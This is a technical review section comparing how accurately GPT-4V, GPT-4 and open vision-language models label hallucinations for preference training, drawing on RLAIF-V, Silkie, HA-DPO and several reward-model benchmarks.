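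The earlier version also includes a third rule, which averages the labeler's confidence in the claims instead of counting rejections. Its pairwise accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 70.0% for counting rejections. All three figures in that version are whole percentages, which would be consistent with a sample of 100 pairs. If the sample was that size, their scores differed by one pair.

Another limitation is that the 90.0% for OmniLMM 12B appears to measure how well it judged responses from LLaVA 1.5 7B, the default model in Yu and colleagues' experiments. In the self-labeling experiment, OmniLMM judged its own responses instead. A model might well miss errors in its own responses that it would notice in another model's, because whatever caused it to mention a bench that isn't in the image could also cause it to confirm the bench when asked.

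### Two results for GPT-4V

GPT-4V's labels on VLFeedback scored 92.3% in *RLAIF-V* and 83.1% in *Silkie*. The *Silkie* figure is the average rate at which three annotators agreed with GPT-4V when they compared 100 randomly chosen pairs of responses, using the guidelines GPT-4V had received.

The two checks used different criteria. Li and colleagues' annotators judged overall quality, which includes helpfulness and ethical considerations. Two people could find the same hallucination in a long description and still disagree about whether a short, correct answer is better. This may explain some of the annotators' disagreement with GPT-4V. Yu and colleagues do not specify their criterion, but they present the figure as evidence about feedback meant to reduce hallucination, so their checkers probably focused on faithfulness.

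The treatment of ties also differs. *RLAIF-V* counts them as agreement, while Li and colleagues do not explain how they handled them. Li and colleagues report an average of 83.1%, which would be impossible if each of three annotators had made a choice on all 100 pairs, because 249 agreements would give 83.0% and 250 would give 83.3%. Some judgments were therefore probably missing or left out, and these may well have been ties.

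If Li and colleagues left ties out, GPT-4V's strict accuracy is 83.1%, and ties would have to make up 54% of the pairs for pair agreement to reach 92.3%. If they counted ties as disagreement, its strict accuracy would be about 92%, and a tie rate of only 9% would explain the entire gap. The second assumption fits the odd average less well, but it shows that the labels behind the two results could be equally accurate.

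The samples differ too, and chance may account for part of the gap. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 83.1% runs from about 75% to 89%. If the *RLAIF-V* check used 26 pairs, the interval around 92.3% runs from about 76% to 98%, so the two intervals mostly overlap.

Neither figure for GPT-4V is directly comparable with the 96.7% for the open model, because the responses came from different sources. In VLFeedback, average ratings range from 4.70 for GPT-4V's own responses to 2.34 for those of MMICL-Vicuna-13B, the weakest model in the pool. Almost any labeler could rank a typical GPT-4V response above a typical MMICL-Vicuna-13B response. Each RLAIF-V pair is two attempts by the same model, which may differ by only one or two claims. These pairs are harder to label correctly, so the same strict accuracy is more impressive on them than on VLFeedback's pairs. But two attempts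 by one model are also more often equally good, which raises pair agreement.

Both projects drop pairs that the labeler scored equally, so the labelers influenced which pairs people could check. A labeler that finds only obvious differences would produce fewer labels, and those labels would look very accurate. None of the agreement figures includes a penalty for pairs the labeler failed to separate.

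### What GPT-4V's ratings measure

Agreement between GPT-4V and people on overall quality would be weak evidence of how well GPT-4V detects hallucinations. Its faithfulness ratings may partly reflect how helpful a response seems, as Li and colleagues suspected. Across the 12 models in their pool, average helpfulness and average faithfulness correlate at 0.98.

This correlation does not prove that GPT-4V confuses the two scales. Stronger models tend to be both more helpful and more faithful, and averages over thousands of responses do not show what happens within individual pairs. The LLaVA-RLHF scores also weakly suggest that GPT-4V can tell the scales apart. The two LLaVA-RLHF models are the only ones with a higher average for helpfulness than for faithfulness (3.49 against 3.40 for the larger one). The larger model ranks second in the pool on helpfulness but ties for fifth on faithfulness.

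The *Silkie* annotators compared only overall quality, so their check doesn't show how well GPT-4V's faithfulness ratings alone match human judgment. *Silkie* describes two kinds of error behind the disagreements. GPT-4V misjudged what was in the image, as with the missed clock, or gave reasons that conflicted with its ratings, as with the inconsistent marks for the barn descriptions. Clearer rating instructions might reduce the second kind of error, but the first affects any method that relies on GPT-4V to look at the image.

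Yu and colleagues considered using GPT-4V as the judge for RefoMB but decided against it because they found that it regularly misjudged whether objects were present and how many there were. This is hard to reconcile with the 92.3% that GPT-4V's labels scored in their own check. One explanation is that most VLFeedback pairs don't depend on such details, since the weaker response is often worse in several ways.

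### GPT-4's judgments in HA-DPO

The check for HA-DPO comes closer to measuring hallucination detection itself. Zhao and colleagues took descriptions of 20 images by three VLMs and compared GPT-4's verdict on each sentence with their own. They did this once with GPT-4 given only the region descriptions from Visual Genome, and again with it also given extra facts that people had written about the images.

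| GPT-4's performance on hallucinated sentences | Visual Genome annotations only | With extra human-written facts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 88.81% | 97.76% |
| Recall | 89.43% | 92.25% |

The first column closely matches the training labels, because Zhao and colleagues added the extra facts only for their evaluation. Citing 97.76% as the precision of HA-DPO's labels would therefore be a mistake. However, they excluded images with too little annotation from training, so GPT-4 may have done slightly better on the training images than on the 20 test images.

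Most of the published percentages fit a sample of 265 sentences, 142 of which were hallucinated. In this reconstruction, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16 true sentences and missed 15 hallucinations when it had only the annotations. With the extra facts, it wrongly flagged 3 and missed 11. Zhao and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose from 88.30% to 95.84%, but the counts give 94.7% for the second figure. The reported precision for sentences that GPT-4 judged correct with the extra facts is 92.60%, but the counts give 91.6%. Without the extra facts, the reported precision and recall for correct sentences match the counts only if the two figures are swapped.

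The extra facts therefore removed most of the false alarms but only about a quarter of the misses, as one would expect if the main problem is incomplete annotations. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4 flags the bicycles in a description of a city street because the annotations do not mention any. It also flags the word "bustling". A person can prevent the bicycle error by adding "there are bicycles" to the facts, but a longer list of facts helps less when GPT-4 fails to detect that a sentence contradicts them.

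The gain from the extra facts may be exaggerated, because people wrote them after noticing that GPT-4 made mistakes where annotations were missing. If they had those mistakes in mind, they would naturally have added the facts needed to correct them. New descriptions of the same images could mention things that the extra facts don't cover.

About one in nine flagged sentences was true, so HA-DPO sometimes replaces a correct statement and teaches the model to avoid it. A missed hallucination stays in the preferred response. Three models each described 20 images, so the 15 misses could leave a hallucination in up to a quarter of the 60 corrected descriptions. A sentence that appears in both responses largely cancels out in the DPO loss, but missed hallucinations don't cancel completely because HA-DPO rewrites the two responses separately.

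The check also doesn't cover the corrections. GPT-4 may correctly detect a hallucination and then write a replacement that is wrong or less informative, which precision and recall on the original sentences don't measure.

We can compare these results with those for RLAIF-V by imagining that GPT-4 labels pairs by counting rejected sentences. Suppose two descriptions have four sentences each, with three hallucinated in one and two in the other, and that GPT-4 makes errors independently at the rates in the reconstruction. After dropping ties, about 89% of its labels would be correct with the annotations alone, and about 97% with the extra facts. Text-only GPT-4 would then be in the same range as the open labelers, without access to the images. However, that range is wide, and the result depends on the pair, since a larger difference in the number of hallucinations would make the task easier.

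A second result supports the idea that the completeness of the text matters more than access to the image. On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 works from a list of objects and a human-written answer, and people accepted its verdict on 85 of 100 pairs, according to Yu and colleagues. On RefoMB, it works from a description that averages 706 words, and people accepted 96 of 100 verdicts. These descriptions required far more human work than Visual Genome's annotations. GPT-4V and GPT-4 wrote the drafts, people corrected and extended them in at least three rounds, and at least two graduate students verified each one. That much work is impractical for a large training set, so the 96% measures GPT-4's performance with good information and can't be assumed to hold for its labels in HA-DPO's data.

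### Disagreement and error among the checkers

All these figures treat the human verdict as correct. People also overlook things, as the repeated corrections to the RefoMB descriptions suggest. Even careful people may disagree about whether a vague statement is wrong or which of two errors is worse. Any agreement figure is therefore less meaningful if people often disagree with each other.

The 83.1% average agreement between GPT-4V and the annotators in *Silkie* illustrates the problem, because it doesn't show how often the three annotators agreed with each other. If each annotator chose a response on every pair, two extremes are possible. At one extreme, all three always made the same choice, and GPT-4V was wrong on 17% of the pairs. At the other, exactly one annotator disagreed with GPT-4V on about half of the pairs, and nobody disagreed on the rest. GPT-4V would then have matched the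 majority on every pair, even though any two annotators would have agreed only 66% of the time on average.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the likely effect. Let $h$ be the probability that an annotator chooses the better response, and let $a$ be the labeler's strict accuracy. If the annotator and the labeler make errors independently, they agree with probability $ah + (1-a)(1-h)$. The table shows what an observed agreement of 83.1% would imply.

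| Annotator's accuracy ($h$) | Agreement between two annotators | Highest possible agreement for a perfect labeler | Strict accuracy implied by 83.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 87% |
| 90% | 82.0% | 90% | 91% |
| 85% | 74.5% | 85% | 97% |

If annotators are right 90% of the time, GPT-4V agrees with them slightly more often than they agree with each other. The less reliable the annotators are, the more accurate GPT-4V must be to reach 83.1% agreement. This reasoning assumes that errors are independent, but people and models probably make errors in many of the same cases, such as small objects and crowded scenes. Shared errors count as agreement and make the labeler look more accurate than it is.

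The same uncertainty applies to datasets that people labeled. The crowdworkers behind LLaVA-RLHF chose between whole responses. Yu and colleagues argue in *RLHF-V* that annotators often disagree on such choices when both responses contain several errors. If the choices are right 90% of the time, their flip rate is 10%, about twice the best estimate for the 34B open model. The two rates would come from different responses, so they wouldn't show that the open model is the better labeler. But we can't assume that human labels are more accurate without checking them too.

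In the *RLAIF-V* checks, human error can instead raise the agreement rate. A checker who misses the hallucination that separates two responses sees a tie, and ties count as agreement. Suppose a labeler gets 20% of its pairs wrong and the checkers miss the decisive error in half of those. If they make no other mistakes, they will accept 90% of the labels instead of 80%. A high agreement rate could therefore come from accurate labels, many ties or hurried checking, and readers can't tell which from the percentage alone.

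## Tests that give all labelers the same items

The human checks in *RLAIF-V* and *Silkie* can't be used to rank the labelers, because each labeler judged different pairs. Several benchmarks instead give every model the same images and responses and compare its verdicts with human-verified answers. In most of them, the model chooses between two whole responses. In a few, it judges whether a single sentence or claim is true, which is closer to what the open model does in RLAIF-V. Papers on these benchmarks usually call the labelers "judges", or "reward models" if they output a score.

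### GPT-4V's lead in early 2024

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) took images and instructions from 14 datasets, including everyday photographs, charts and math problems, and collected about 17,000 responses from six VLMs. Six team members judged the responses by hand, and the VLMs then did the same three tasks: rating a response from 1 to 5, choosing the better of two responses or declaring a tie, and ranking a batch of responses.

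| Judge | Ratings: correlation with people | Pairs: accuracy with ties | Pairs: accuracy without ties | Rankings: distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.490 | 63.6% | 77.3% | 0.361 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.304 | 50.9% | 61.5% | 0.432 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B (open) | 0.184 | 46.0% | 64.8% | 0.501 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B (open) | 0.225 | 38.4% | 50.4% | 0.597 |

The distance in the last column is 0 when the model's ranking matches the human one exactly, so lower is better. GPT-4V did best on all three tasks, but its ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings.

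LLaVA-1.6 34B, also called LLaVA-NeXT 34B, is the labeler in RLAIF-V. Its ratings hardly correlated with people's, and the LLaVA models gave most responses about 4 out of 5. Yet it chose the better response in 64.8% of the pairs without ties, slightly more often than Gemini. The same model can evidently be very poor at rating responses but passable at comparing them. *RLAIF-V* cites this benchmark as a reason for not asking open models to score whole responses.

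The gap between GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.6 34B also depended on the type of image. In pairs without ties, GPT-4V led 80.4% to 60.7% on COCO photographs and 84.9% to 38.1% on charts. On questions about text in images, the gap was much smaller, at 80.5% to 75.0%.

These results are weaker evidence about hallucination than they seem, because people's preferences must often have been predictable from the text alone. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4V judge a sample of 425 pairs without the images, and it agreed with people on 86.8% of the pairs without ties. Agreement was 87.8% when GPT-4V had a written description of the image. On the full set, with the images, it had been 77.3%. The samples differ, so this comparison doesn't show that images made GPT-4V worse.

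Length is one such cue. When Chen and colleagues had text-only GPT-4 lengthen the answers without changing their meaning, GPT-4V's ratings rose by 0.6 points on average and Gemini's by 0.75. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses this benchmark's pairs to study a related tendency, "informativeness bias". A labeler with this bias would be risky to use for hallucination data.

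### Pairs that small models misjudged

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test with 1,250 pairs, of which 749 concern hallucination. The hallucination pairs come from the public datasets of RLAIF-V and RLHF-V and from POVID, a dataset whose rejected responses are correct descriptions with errors inserted.

Li and colleagues wanted pairs that would remain difficult for stronger models. They had four small open models judge every candidate pair three times, with the responses in random order, and kept only pairs on which all four models disagreed with the dataset's label. This left 3,785 pairs, including some on general instructions. People then cut these to 932 by removing pairs with wrong labels, unclear images, two wrong responses, or responses that differed only in style.

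About three quarters of the pairs failed this check, but the share of wrong labels in the original datasets is probably far lower. The 3,785 pairs were selected because four models contradicted their labels, and such pairs are more likely to be mislabeled.

Random choices would score 50% on the final benchmark. Many open models scored far lower on the hallucination pairs, including Qwen2-VL 7B with 19.1%. Qwen2-VL 7B was almost bound to score low because it was one of the four models used to select the pairs, so its score doesn't mean that its labels on ordinary data would be worse than random ones.

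The selection made the test harder for proprietary models too. On randomly sampled pairs with the same mix of tasks, Gemini models scored above 95%. On the selected hallucination pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 72.5% and GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4V, scored 67.6%. The large proprietary models and the small open ones must make errors on many of the same images and statements, because the selection would have made little difference to the proprietary models' scores if the two groups' errors were unrelated.

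Models closely related to the four small ones are at a particular disadvantage. Qwen2-VL 72B, the larger version of one of the four, scored only 32.8%. Llama 3.2 90B, which is not closely related to any of them, scored 57.3%, ahead of two proprietary models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (55.0%) and GPT-4o-mini (34.5%). Part of the apparent gap between open and proprietary judges in this benchmark therefore comes from how Li and colleagues chose the pairs.

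They also sorted 895 pairs by type of error, including 531 about whether an object exists, 184 about recognition, 69 about an attribute and 60 about a count. GPT-4o-mini misjudged 67.9% of the existence pairs, and Qwen2-VL 7B misjudged 80.9% of the recognition pairs. The larger Qwen model misjudged fewer of the count pairs than the smaller one (55.9% against 74.1%), but with about 60 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 12 points.

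The pairs are ones that small models got wrong, so these rates don't show which errors are hardest to detect in ordinary responses. The categories are also broad. "Recognition" includes text in the image, positions, scenes and faces, so the benchmark gives no separate result for reading text. It also has no separate category for relations between objects.

### Pairs without this selection

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a useful contrast because model errors played no part in choosing its pairs of long responses. It has 5,211 pairs in total, on topics that range from photographs to math and safety. The part closest to visual hallucination, "general correctness", has 623 pairs of long image descriptions and answers to open-ended instructions.

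For these pairs, Yasunaga and colleagues took responses from two VLMs drawn at random from a pool of six, and three expert annotators judged each response. A pair entered this category if the majority found one response correct and the other incorrect. The annotators looked only for major errors, including major omissions, so an accurate but very vague description could be marked "incorrect". With these instructions, all three annotators agreed on correctness 75% of the time, up from 61% in an earlier trial.

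The table compares six models that took both tests. Random choices would score 50% in every column.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench: hallucination | Multimodal RewardBench: general correctness | Multimodal RewardBench: short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.5% | 63.5% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o | 67.6% | 62.6% | 87.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.0% | 62.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B (open) | 57.3% | 60.0% | 77.1% |
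| Llama 3.2 11B (open) | 38.4% | 57.8% | 55.8% |
| Molmo 7B (open) | 31.8% | 56.8% | 60.3% |

On general correctness, the two small open models scored above chance, and GPT-4o beat Llama 90B by 2.6 points, a gap that chance could easily produce with 623 pairs. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-4o led Llama 90B by 71.5% to 62.4%, but general correctness accounts for only about 3% of that lead. The rest comes mainly from short questions, social bias, specialist knowledge, math and code, so the overall scores would be misleading as evidence about hallucination labels.

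No model did well on general correctness, though. Scores were about 60%, compared with 83% to 97% in the *RLAIF-V* and *Silkie* checks. Ties can't raise the scores here, and most of the responses came from much stronger models than LLaVA 1.5 7B, so errors in them may be harder to notice. The annotators' concern with omissions could also have lowered agreement.

The last column covers 1,200 questions with short answers, such as a number or a multiple-choice option. The four larger models did far better on these than on long responses, which supports the idea behind RLAIF-V that a labeler works better when it has one small thing to check. But the images and questions differ between the two columns, and the two small models gained little or nothing. A shorter question won't necessarily help a weak model detect a detail it would otherwise miss.

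### Detecting single errors

A test of how well a labeler checks claims needs human verdicts on each claim. *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) introduced MHaluBench, which has labels for segments of a response and for the individual claims in each segment. Its image-to-text part covers 200 captions and 200 answers to questions, according to *ZINA* (2025), a paper on detecting and correcting hallucinations.

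This benchmark tests HSA-DPO's open detector, which was trained on the output of GPT-4 and GPT-4V. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built the detector by fine-tuning an open VLM from the InternVL family. It checks each sentence of a response and gives the type of any hallucination (object, attribute or relationship), its severity from 1 to 3, and reasons.

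On MHaluBench, the open detector had a higher macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and true claims) than GPT-4V. The open detector scored 85.5% without additional visual tools, while GPT-4V scored 79.1% without them and 81.6% with them. On whole segments, the open detector scored 85.2% and GPT-4V scored 81.7%.

GPT-4V supplied only some of the detector's training labels, by checking answers to reasoning questions. Text-only GPT-4 checked the image descriptions, using human annotations of the objects, attributes and positions in the image. Much of the detector's skill may therefore come from those annotations. The benchmark compares the detector with GPT-4V working from the image, not with the labels it learned from, so the result does not show that a student surpassed its teacher.

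Xiao and colleagues also labeled their own benchmark, MFHaluBench, and used it to compare the detector with GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.6 34B, which were each given a couple of examples in the prompt. The precision, recall and accuracy of all three imply that about 54% of the segments contained hallucinations. We can use that share to calculate how often each model flagged a true segment.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | True segments flagged (calculated) | Strict accuracy in the example below |
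|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 55.5% | 100% | 94% | 68% |
| GPT-4V | 59.7% | 98.7% | 78% | 72% |
| Xiao and colleagues' detector | 87.8% | 88.8% | 14% | 96% |

LLaVA found every hallucination because it flagged almost every segment, and GPT-4V was not much better. Their F1 scores of 71.4% and 74.4% look better than they are, since a detector that flags every segment would score about 70%.

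The last column shows how such errors would affect preference labels. Suppose each pair consists of two five-segment responses, one with three hallucinated segments and the other with one. The labeler prefers the response with fewer flagged segments and drops ties. If errors are independent and occur at the rates in the table, GPT-4V would label 72% of the remaining pairs correctly, and the open detector 96%. LLaVA would lose about 70% of the pairs to ties.

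In the *RLAIF-V* check, people accepted 96.7% of the labels from the same LLaVA model. Ties and easier pairs may explain part of the difference, but how the model is asked probably matters too. A model that labels nearly every segment hallucinated when it writes a verdict could still give "yes" a higher probability than "no" for most true claims when asked about each one separately, as in RLAIF-V.

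The open detector had an advantage on MFHaluBench because the same team designed its training labels and the test. This matters most for naming the type of hallucination, where the detector scored 74.3% and GPT-4V scored 40.6%. MHaluBench is the fairer test because another team built it, and the detector's lead there is only about four to six points.

Other datasets locate errors more precisely or cover more kinds of text. M-HalDetect has 16,000 human annotations of segments in image captions. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) argues that most such datasets contain short descriptions from a narrow range of subjects, while current VLMs write long ones. MHALO uses a specially trained detector to locate errors at the level of single tokens, but *HalluScope* (2026) criticizes MHALO for distinguishing only coarse types of error.

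The R²-HalBench dataset, from *Seeing is Believing* (2025), separates errors about objects, attributes and relations. It contains 3,000 detailed object descriptions from 18 VLMs, each checked by three annotators. The VLMs made all of the errors themselves, so the dataset is more realistic than a test with inserted errors. A labeler that notices inserted errors may still miss the mistakes that VLMs tend to make.

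### Open judges in 2025 and 2026

GPT-4o has replaced GPT-4V as the proprietary model that papers usually use as a reference, and some newer papers also include Gemini 2.5 Pro. Open models have become much better judges, both with and without special training.

Among models without such training, Qwen2.5-VL 72B scored 46.7% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs according to *Learning What Matters* (2026), up from 32.8% for Qwen2-VL 72B. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested judges in many languages on a subset of VL-RewardBench that isn't limited to hallucination, and the next-generation Qwen3-VL 32B scored 69.6% in English. GPT-4o had scored 65.8% on the full benchmark. The four-point lead isn't reliable because the items differ, but the large gap of 2024 has gone.

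A comparison with a newer proprietary model gave a similar result, but on video. In *You Only Judge Once* (2026), Qwen3-VL 32B averaged 65.8% over five categories of a video benchmark, compared with 63.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Training models to judge responses raises their scores further. *VL-RewardBench* tested two versions of LLaVA-Critic, an open 7B model trained this way. The version that scored each response separately improved on its base model by 14.7 points overall. It also scored 9.1 points higher on hallucination than the version that compared two responses, which is consistent with RLAIF-V's practice of scoring responses separately. The improvement may not carry over to other settings, since LLaVA-Critic 7B scored below 50% in *Lost in Translation*.

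In January 2025, *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* presented a 7B reward model that matched GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 65.8% on VL-RewardBench. Its average over the benchmark's three categories was higher than GPT-4o's (70.0% against 62.4%). The highest hallucination scores come from later open judges in *Learning What Matters* and *Rationale Matters* (2026). The only judge in the table below trained without human preference labels is from *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

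| Judge | Type | Accuracy on VL-RewardBench hallucination pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 72B | Open, no judge training | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Open, no judge training | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B from Lin and colleagues | Open, trained on its own judgments | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 67.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Proprietary | 72.5% |
| VL-MDR | Open, trained judge | 75.2% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | Open, trained judge | 79.8% |
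| R1-Reward | Open, trained judge | 85.7% |
| Proxy-GRM | Open, trained judge | 93.1% |

The highest scores in this table may be inflated, because the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench come from public preference datasets, which are also an obvious source of training data for judges. A judge trained on these pairs may have memorized the right answers, so a score of 93.1% is convincing only if the judge's training data excluded the pairs.

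Judges that learn without human preference labels avoid much of this problem. Lin and colleagues had Llama 3.2 11B write image descriptions and then insert errors into some of them, such as by changing a number or an object's color. For questions with short answers, they treated the model's most frequent answer as correct. The model then judged pairs of responses, and they trained it on the judgments that matched the intended label whichever response came first.

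After four rounds, the model's accuracy on the hallucination pairs rose from 30.4% to 51.4%, despite a temporary drop to 42.6% in the third round. This is a large improvement, but only to about the level of chance. The model beat GPT-4o in only one category of VL-RewardBench, general instructions (50.3% against 49.1%). On Multimodal RewardBench's general questions it hardly improved, from 59.0% to 59.1%. The training may have corrected a bias that VL-RewardBench's selection of items exposes, but not made the model much better at judging ordinary responses.

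Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) got better results with less training in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They left Qwen3-VL unchanged and trained only a small linear scorer on its internal representations. The preferred responses were captions from the web, and most of the rejected ones were the same captions with an automatic edit, such as changing "a red fence" to "a blue fence". Nobody had to label the pairs, but the team used a labeled benchmark to choose which layer's representations to use.

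With the 32B version of Qwen3-VL, this scorer beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench. It was about level with GPT-4o on Multimodal RewardBench and on its successor, MMRB2, which also covers generating and editing images. Prompting the same Qwen model to judge worked better on MMRB2, averaging 64.6% against the scorer's 59.9%. The open model could apparently already judge, and the edited captions were a cheap way to use some of that ability.

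Open judges have thus caught up with GPT-4o on these tests. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so beating it doesn't show that they match the best proprietary models of 2026 at detecting hallucinations.

A high benchmark score may also be a poor guide to choosing a judge. Li and colleagues split their edited captions into two halves, according to whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could detect the edit, and trained a scorer on each half. The two scorers performed about equally on the benchmark overall but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations. Another scorer, retrained on a VLM's own errors, did worse on every benchmark. Yet when it chose among several candidate captions, the share of captions with hallucinated objects was 5.1 points lower than in the VLM's ordinary output.

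## Training experiments that change the label source

A more accurate labeler is useful only if the model trained on its labels hallucinates less. The cleanest test would be to have two labelers judge the same responses, then train a copy of the same VLM on each set of labels. Most published experiments also change something else, such as the prompts, the models that wrote the responses, or the criterion the labeler applied, and these changes can affect the results as much as the labeler does.

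### Four sets of labels for LLaVA 1.5 7B

In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on the same amount of data from each of four sources. The table lists their results with the pair agreement from their human checks, sorted by agreement. The base model's scores come from their main results.

| Labels | Pair agreement | Object HalBench: responses with a hallucination | Object HalBench: hallucinated mentions | AMBER accuracy | AMBER F1 |
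|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 54.5% | 27.8% | 73.5% | 77.7% |
| Open model, whole responses | 66.7% | 53.1% | 26.2% | 73.5% | 77.7% |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% | 17.5% | 75.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4V (VLFeedback) | 92.3% | 37.9% | 21.0% | 72.8% | 82.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% | 10.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |

Models hallucinated less when trained on labels that people accepted more often, except in the middle of the range. There, people accepted GPT-4V's labels slightly more often than OmniLMM's, but the model trained on GPT-4V's labels hallucinated more.

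This break in the order is weak evidence by itself. Object HalBench has 300 test cases, so a 4.9-point gap between two equally good models would arise by chance about 20% of the time. The difference in agreement between the two labelers is also well within sampling error. Chance is much less likely to explain the 17-point gap between models trained on GPT-4V's labels and on the 34B labeler's, though the two labelers' pair agreement differs by only 4.4 points.

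That gap doesn't necessarily come from label accuracy, though. VLFeedback has different prompts, its responses come from 12 models instead of LLaVA 1.5 7B, and its labels are averages of helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics scores. Because all of these change at once, the experiment can't show whether GPT-4V or the open model is the better labeler.

The comparison between the 12B and 34B labelers is much better controlled, because both judged claims by the same procedure. Training on the 34B labels lowered the hallucination rate by a further 12.4 points, about 3.5 times the standard error. The two labelers would still have discarded different pairs as ties. Each also has only one training result, so the results don't show how much the rate varies between training runs. Even so, this is the best evidence in the table that a more accurate labeler produces a better model.

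The model trained on whole-response scores hardly changed, and its AMBER scores match the base model's to the decimal. This fits the suspicion that an agreement of 66.7% may be no better than chance once ties are accounted for. Random labels push the model toward accuracy on some pairs and away from it on others, so their effects largely cancel. Yu and colleagues replaced only the scoring step in this condition, but the new prompt asked about helpfulness as well as trustworthiness, so the labeler's task was both harder and broader.

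GPT-4V's labels also had an odd effect on AMBER, where accuracy fell slightly while F1 rose by almost five points. AMBER treats "no" as the positive answer, so this combination means that the model said "no" more often. If $A$ is the accuracy and $F$ the F1 over all questions, the share of questions that the model correctly answers with "no" is

$$\frac{F\,(1-A)}{2\,(1-F)}$$

By this formula, correct "no" answers rose from 46% of all questions to 65%, while correct "yes" answers fell from 27% to 8%, so the model answered "yes" much less often. Correct "yes" answers fell to 21% with the 34B labeler and rose to 31% with the 12B one.

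### One labeler, two scoring rules

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues kept the labeler's verdicts on individual claims and changed only the scoring rule, from the share of claims rejected to the number rejected.

| Result | Share of claims rejected | Number of rejected claims |
|---|---|---|
| Pair agreement | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| Object HalBench, responses | 27.1% | 13.3% |
| Object HalBench, mentions | 13.9% | 7.5% |
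| MHumanEval, responses | 53.4% | 41.8% |
| AMBER accuracy | 78.1% | 79.9% |

The rule that people agreed with more often also produced the better model on every test. The MHumanEval result is valuable because people judged the responses, but its 11.6-point gap on 146 samples is only about twice the standard error.

Response length may explain part of the difference, because counting rejected claims favors short responses and a model that writes less has fewer chances to make an error. Length is probably not the whole explanation, since the share of mentions that were hallucinated also fell by almost half.

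Shorter responses can also lower that share. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, found that VLMs mention fewer real objects and more invented ones toward the end of a description, so cutting the last sentences would remove the least accurate part. Average response lengths for the two trained models would show how much this matters, but Yu and colleagues report only hallucination scores and AMBER results here.

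The two experiments also show that pair agreement alone does not predict how often a trained model will hallucinate. Pair agreement for the 34B labeler's counts was 96.7% in both, yet the trained models hallucinated in 20.6% of responses in one experiment and 13.3% in the other, presumably because the amount of data, the prompts or the number of training rounds differed.

### Human corrections against open-model labels

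Yu and colleagues also compared human and open-model feedback on the image-description prompts from RLHF-V. They trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on three kinds of pairs.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Object HalBench, responses | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another VLM's text, corrected by people | The same text before correction | 28.5% | 76.4% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B's text, chosen by LLaVA-NeXT 34B | LLaVA 1.5 7B's text | 10.1% | 80.1% |
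| Another VLM's text, corrected by people | LLaVA 1.5 7B's text | 25.7% | 73.3% |

The open-model labels gave far better training results than the human corrections, but the last row makes it unlikely that the open model labeled more accurately than people. In that experiment, Yu and colleagues kept the model's own rejected responses and replaced the preferred ones with text that people had already corrected. They report that this made the feedback more precise and the preferred responses better, yet the hallucination rate was still two and a half times as high as with the open model's choices.

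Each of the poor results has a proposed explanation. When the preferred and rejected responses come from different writers, the model can learn to imitate the preferred writer's style instead of learning to avoid false claims. When both responses come from other VLMs, the corrections may address mistakes that LLaVA 1.5 7B seldom makes.

The public RLHF-V dataset contains no responses from LLaVA 1.5 7B. Its responses come mainly from Muffin and the first LLaVA model. Yu and colleagues compared the models across the eight question types in MMHal-Bench and found that LLaVA 1.5's scores had a correlation of −0.09 with Muffin's and −0.08 with the first LLaVA model's. This suggests that LLaVA 1.5 does poorly on different question types from the other two.

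These correlations are too imprecise to support strong conclusions. Each is calculated from only eight averages of 12 questions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.7. Leaving out the questions about attributes changes the correlation with the first LLaVA model from −0.08 to about 0.32. The scores also measure how well each model answered a type of question, so they are weak evidence of which particular objects it tends to invent.

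RLHF-V's own released model provides some indirect support. It was trained from Muffin, the model whose responses the annotators had corrected, and it hallucinated in 12.2% of responses on the same test. But Muffin is a larger model, and RLHF-V's training gave extra weight to the corrected words. Either difference could also explain why human corrections worked better there.

### Responses from other models

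Labels made from one VLM's responses can also reduce hallucination in other VLMs. Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B, LLaVA 1.5 13B, MiniCPM-V and MiniCPM-V 2 on data from the first training round of their 12B model. OmniLMM had both written and judged the responses in that data. Hallucination fell in all four models, in some cases by more than it had in OmniLMM.

The model in training therefore doesn't have to write the responses itself. Another difference between the OmniLMM data and the RLHF-V data may have helped. LLaVA 1.5's scores by question type correlate at 0.81 with OmniLMM's, which is consistent with the idea that models benefit from corrections to mistakes they share. Both responses in each pair also came from OmniLMM, so style gave the model few clues about which one to prefer.

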